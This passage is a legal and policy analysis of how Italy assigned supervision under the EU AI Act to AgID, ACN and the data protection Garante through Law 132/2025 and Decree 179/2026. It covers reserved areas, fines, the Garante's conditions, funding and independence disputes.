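The coordination committee has the same three members as in the original bill. The three financial supervisors send senior representatives when the committee discusses matters within their remit, but the Garante has no right to do so.

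Article 20 of Law 132/2025 does not forbid the government to instruct the agencies on individual cases. Such an instruction would still be unlawful because Article 70 of the AI Act applies directly, but an explicit ban would have given agency heads a clear rule to cite when refusing a minister.

The more serious gap concerns the reserved areas, which Article 20 does not mention. Paragraph 2 makes ACN the market surveillance authority for everything except finance, so on a plain reading ACN also supervises AI for the police, borders and courts. Paragraph 4 does not fill the gap, because it only preserves the Garante's existing powers, while the AI Act requires the state to designate an authority for these areas. Article 15 of the law adds to the confusion by having the justice ministry authorise the use of AI in the ordinary courts until the AI Act is fully in operation. The ministry must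 first consult AgID and ACN, but the article gives the Garante no role.

Other articles tie the two agencies more closely to the government's industrial policy. Under Article 19, the Prime Minister's digital department writes the national AI strategy in agreement with both agencies. Article 23 authorises up to €1 billion of public investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, and gives ACN seats on the governing bodies of the venture capital funds involved. ACN may therefore have to inspect, and perhaps fine, a company in which it helped to invest public money. ACN's representatives are unpaid, but Article 23 has no rule separating them from its inspectors. This is a more concrete conflict of interest than the Prime Minister's power to appoint ACN's head, but it played little part in the argument over independence.

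Articles 19 and 20 meet almost none of the requests that the Garante made in August 2024. They give it no say in the strategy, no seat on the committee and no role in the test environments. AgID and ACN do not have to send it case files or ask for its opinion. The Garante had wanted a more explicit clause on its powers and got one general sentence that also covers AGCOM. Its most substantial new task comes from Article 8, which requires public and non-profit bodies to notify it before they process health data for certain AI research. It then has 30 days to block the processing.

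The Garante had also asked to be listed among the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the AI Act. Each member state had to publish this list and send it to the Commission by 2 November 2024. Many did so at least in part, but Italy did not, as Paolucci pointed out on the legal site EU Law Live after the Senate's final vote. The omission mattered less for the Garante, whose Article 77 powers come from the Act itself, than for bodies whose status was less clear and for companies that needed to know which authorities could ask for their documents.

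## October 2025 to December 2026: the decree that gave the authorities their powers

Law 132/2025 named AgID and ACN but left their detailed powers to a later decree, which the government had twelve months to adopt. The AI Act's bans on certain practices had applied since February 2025, and its duties to disclose chatbots and AI-generated content followed on 2 August 2026 (Fabi, 2026, *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*). Both took effect before the decree existed, so at first Italy had no detailed rules on how AgID and ACN could inspect or fine anyone for breaking them.

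On 10 June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees. Government Act no. 421 covered the authorities' powers, as well as training, work and health care. Government Act no. 418 covered police use of AI and civil and criminal liability. Alfredo Mantovano, an under-secretary at the Prime Minister's office, presented the decrees as the product of "constant dialogue" with the EU, according to *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* (Briotti, 2026).

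That dialogue may explain why the draft decree made the Garante the market surveillance authority for the reserved areas, the most important change since Law 132/2025. Article 20 of the law had not mentioned these areas, and in June 2025 the Commission had asked every member state to show that its authority for them was independent enough.

The final text, Decree 179/2026, is dated 7 October, three days before the deadline. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* reports that it entered into force on 23 October and confirms that it kept the division of roles, including the Garante's. The details of procedure, fines and funding come from the draft, the Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo*, and some may have changed, since the final decree has 54 articles and the draft had 51.

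### Who supervises what

AgID approves certifiers and monitors them with regular and extraordinary audits. Under the draft, it must hear a certifier's side before limiting or withdrawing the certifier's status, and it can fine certifiers that fail to meet their duties. AgID may use Italy's national accreditation body for some of this work.

ACN supervises every AI system that neither the decree nor the AI Act assigns to another authority. Where AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the draft requires ACN and the authority for that product to supervise it jointly. The Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS keep supervision of high-risk systems in finance.

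Four systems show how the division works.

| System | Market surveillance authority | Other bodies involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that ranks job applicants | ACN | The Garante, under the GDPR |
| A bank's credit scoring of loan applicants | Bank of Italy | The Garante, under the GDPR |
| Face recognition for the police | Garante | A judicial authority, which authorises real-time identification |
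| A tool that helps officials assess asylum applications | Garante | None under the decree |

A system's purpose usually matters more than who uses it. If the bank in the second row also buys the hiring software in the first, ACN supervises that software, in cooperation with the financial supervisors. Studio Cataldi's summary lists biometrics and emotion recognition among the Garante's areas, which is too broad. Article 74(8) covers biometric systems only when they are used for policing, borders, justice or democracy, so ACN also supervises software that detects callers' emotions for a call centre.

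Police face recognition involves the most steps. If the system needs outside certification, the Garante certifies it and later inspects it as market surveillance authority. This awkward combination comes from the AI Act, not the Italian decree. To identify people in public in real time, the police also need permission from a judicial authority under the companion Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). In 2024 the Garante had hoped to give that permission itself. In June the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, responded to fears of surveillance by saying that police AI would not be a "Big Brother", Briotti reported.

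The table simplifies the boundary between ACN and the Garante. Article 74(8) covers only high-risk systems. For other systems in the same settings, such as a chatbot that answers questions on a police website, the draft requires ACN and the Garante to cooperate. A supplier can also claim that its product for the police is not high-risk. The draft makes ACN responsible for the AI Act's procedure for checking such claims.

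The banned practices raise a more serious difficulty. The AI Act forbids, for instance, predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. Such a system is prohibited rather than high-risk, so on a literal reading it falls under ACN's general role and outside the Garante's reserved areas. ACN would then have to enforce the ban against police forces with which it cooperates on cybersecurity. The Act probably allows this, because its structural independence requirement covers only the reserved areas. But it leaves a gap in independent supervision where the case for it is strongest, although the Garante could still act under data protection law.

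### What ACN can do, and how far the government can steer it

The draft gives ACN the inspection powers in the AI Act and in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, including unannounced on-site inspections. ACN can open a case on its own initiative or in response to a report of a serious incident, a complaint that is not manifestly unfounded, or a tip from another authority. When companies test high-risk AI in real conditions before sale, ACN can also inspect the test, on site or remotely.

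ACN does not fully control how it uses these powers. The draft leaves the details of its inspections and corrective measures to a regulation that the Prime Minister adopts on ACN's proposal. Such general rules are compatible with functional independence because they do not decide individual cases, but they could make some cases harder to open, for example by requiring extra steps before ACN inspects a ministry.

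The draft also gives the coordination committee at the Prime Minister's office more influence. The committee can give the authorities common guidance on the guidelines they issue and their cooperation agreements, and AgID and ACN must tell it when they start negotiating such agreements. It also sets priorities for the national test environment and the order in which companies enter it. The Garante still has no seat on the committee.

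Neither Law 132/2025 nor the draft's articles on the two agencies bar the government from instructing them in individual cases, so Article 70 of the AI Act is still the only rule against such instructions.

The draft's section on market surveillance has articles on the powers of ACN and of the financial supervisors, but none on the Garante's. One article names ACN as the competent authority for corrective measures on AI systems, with an exception only for finance. The Garante can probably still take these measures in the areas reserved to it, since another article names it as the authority there and a third lets every market surveillance authority impose fines. But a supplier fighting an order from the Garante would probably argue that it lacks the power to issue one.

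### Lower fines for users of AI

The draft sets the highest fines at the levels in the AI Act, but several others are much lower. The maximum for each breach is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is the lower of the two.

| Breach | Maximum in the draft decree | Maximum in the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
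| Duties of companies that supply high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| Disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content | €5 million or 1.5% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of certifiers | €3 million or 1.5% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of organisations that use high-risk systems | €1 million or 0.5% | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |

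A bank with a turnover of €2 billion that let its credit scoring run without proper human oversight could be fined up to €60 million under the AI Act, but up to €10 million under the draft. It is doubtful that a state may lower the ceiling for a whole class of breaches, because the Act sets the ceilings itself and requires states to write their penalty rules within its terms. The government could argue that the Act's figures are upper limits and that states may stay below them.

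For minor breaches, an authority can publish a statement naming the organisation or order it to stop, instead of imposing a fine. If the organisation ignores the order, it faces a fine up to a third higher than the one for the original breach.

The AI Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, but the draft's section on penalties has no rule on this. The omission is important in the reserved areas, where the systems' users are mostly police forces, immigration offices and courts. These bodies have no turnover on which to base a percentage fine, and any fine would move money from one part of the state to another. Orders to correct or withdraw a system are likely to matter more than fines in these areas.

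### The Garante's four conditions

The Garante found the draft "broadly consistent" with the AI Act in its opinion of 14 July, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026). It did not reopen the choice of AgID and ACN, and it no longer made a seat on the coordination committee a condition of its approval. Its four conditions were about making its new role work:

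- the power to issue guidelines in the reserved areas, which the draft gave to AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors;
- its own procedure for imposing fines, including the rules on where the money goes;
- a decision on who is liable if it wrongly certifies a biometric system;
- a place in the test environment for projects that use personal data.

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, repeated all four before two committees of the Chamber of Deputies that month. In his evidence, *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, he again said that the AI Act required Italy to designate the Garante for the reserved areas. He mentioned only in a parenthesis the larger role the Garante had wanted.

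It is unconfirmed whether the final decree met any of the four conditions. If it did not, two of them would matter less than they seem to, because the AI Act applies directly. Any national authority under the Act may give guidance on it, and the Garante is now one of them. The Act also requires AgID and ACN to involve data protection authorities in test environments that use personal data. Companies also have a reason to want the Garante involved, because if it has supervised a project and the company has followed its guidance in good faith, the Garante cannot fine the company under the GDPR for what happened in the test.

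Italian law has to settle the other two conditions, both of which are partly about money. Under the Privacy Code, half of the Garante's fines go into a fund for its own work. The draft returns the fines imposed by ACN and AgID to those agencies and leaves the financial supervisors under their existing rules, but has no provision for the Garante's fines. It applies general law on procedure only where an authority has no rules of its own, so the Garante could probably use its usual procedure even without an explicit reference.

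The AI Act requires a certifier to carry liability insurance unless the state accepts liability. Stanzione preferred that the state accept it. Otherwise, an authority that already complains of a lack of funds would have to pay for insurance against mistakes in certifying police systems.

The draft forbids employers to take decisions such as dismissals solely by automated means, and requires a person with real authority to make the final decision. In its one non-binding observation, the Garante also suggested extending these rules to evaluations that significantly affect a worker's job, such as performance ratings.

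The decree includes a weaker form of the file exchange that the Garante had asked for in August 2024. AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors must set up ways of coordinating with the Garante so that they share relevant information promptly and in full "where necessary". They do not have to send it every case that involves personal data or ask for its opinion.

### New tasks without new money

According to the Governo italiano's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), the report on the draft's costs, the authorities must carry out their tasks with the staff, equipment and funds they already have. Stanzione acknowledged that the government had no choice at this stage, because Article 27 of Law 132/2025 rules out new spending, but he warned that the lack of new money could significantly weaken the whole supervisory system.

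He called the gap between the Garante's staff and its growing tasks "dramatic" and said it had far fewer people than its counterparts in other member states. As in 2024, he gave no numbers, so the complaint is hard to assess. The Garante also wrote in its opinion that its funding was insufficient for its many tasks, including those in the reserved areas, and asked for a general review.

In support of the Garante's original request, Stanzione argued in 2024 that it could start quickly because it already existed. If the complaint is right and the Garante lacks staff for the reserved areas, it would have struggled even more with the whole Act, unless Parliament had given it more money. The government chose AgID and ACN for their expertise, but they too need enough staff to inspect systems across the economy.

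The draft gives the two agencies some sources of income. Certifiers pay for AgID's checks on them. A decree by the Prime Minister, due within 90 days, is to set out how to calculate the cost of supervising products that turn out to break the rules. Each agency also receives the money from its fines, with priority for AI work. This gives the agencies a reason to fine companies, which slightly weakens the fear that they will be too lenient. But the income arrives only after an agency has inspected somebody, so it can't cover the first costs. ACN can also ask for help from the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, which reduces its need for staff somewhat.

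Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires states to give their authorities adequate resources. A no-new-spending clause does not automatically breach this requirement, since a state might already have enough staff or reassign people from other work. Whether Italy complies depends on how many qualified people each authority assigns to AI, which the clause does not specify.

### Disputes about the Garante itself

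The Garante works with AgID and ACN, and also supervises them because both agencies process personal data. The Garante sanctioned AgID in May 2026, while the government was preparing the draft decree. The sanction shows that the Garante was willing to act against a body that answers to the Prime Minister, which is the kind of independence needed in the reserved areas. Because the sanction was imposed under data protection law, it does not show that AgID would be a poor judge of certifiers.

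The Garante's own independence has been in dispute since late 2025. That November, opposition parties called on its board to resign after *Report*, an investigative programme on the public broadcaster RAI, made accusations about members' political ties. The board rejected the accusations and refused to resign.

The Garante's legal guarantees stop a government from dismissing an inconvenient board, but they also protect a board that critics consider too close to the government. Parliament elects the members, so a governing majority can influence who they are, even though it cannot instruct them afterwards. This weakens any claim that the Garante is above politics, but it does not make ACN more independent or affect the Garante's legal eligibility for the reserved areas, which depends on the rules for appointment, removal and funding.

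### What the authorities can enforce before December 2027

Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, none of the four systems in the example has to meet the high-risk requirements before 2 December 2027. Until then, the Garante has its new role in the reserved areas but almost nothing to enforce there under the AI Act. ACN cannot yet order a company to correct hiring software merely because the software lacks the documentation or human oversight that the high-risk requirements call for.

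The delay makes it harder to judge the choice of authorities. The main worry about ACN is that it will be lenient with the state, and the clearest evidence would be its decisions in cases against ministries. Few such cases can arise while the high-risk duties are suspended, so a low number of cases in 2027 would not prove that ACN is lenient or that Italian organisations comply.

ACN can already act against banned practices and enforce the disclosure duties that have applied since August. The Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. A complaint that a public body uses it on employees would test ACN's independence, because ACN would have to act against another part of the state.

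The agencies first have to write many of their own rules. Under the draft, ACN must set procedures for complaints and fines, propose the Prime Minister's regulation on its inspections, and agree with AgID on how to register high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. AgID needs a regulation on its own fines, and the two agencies must set up the test environment together. If the final text kept the draft's 90-day deadline, the decree on supervision costs is due by 21 January 2027.
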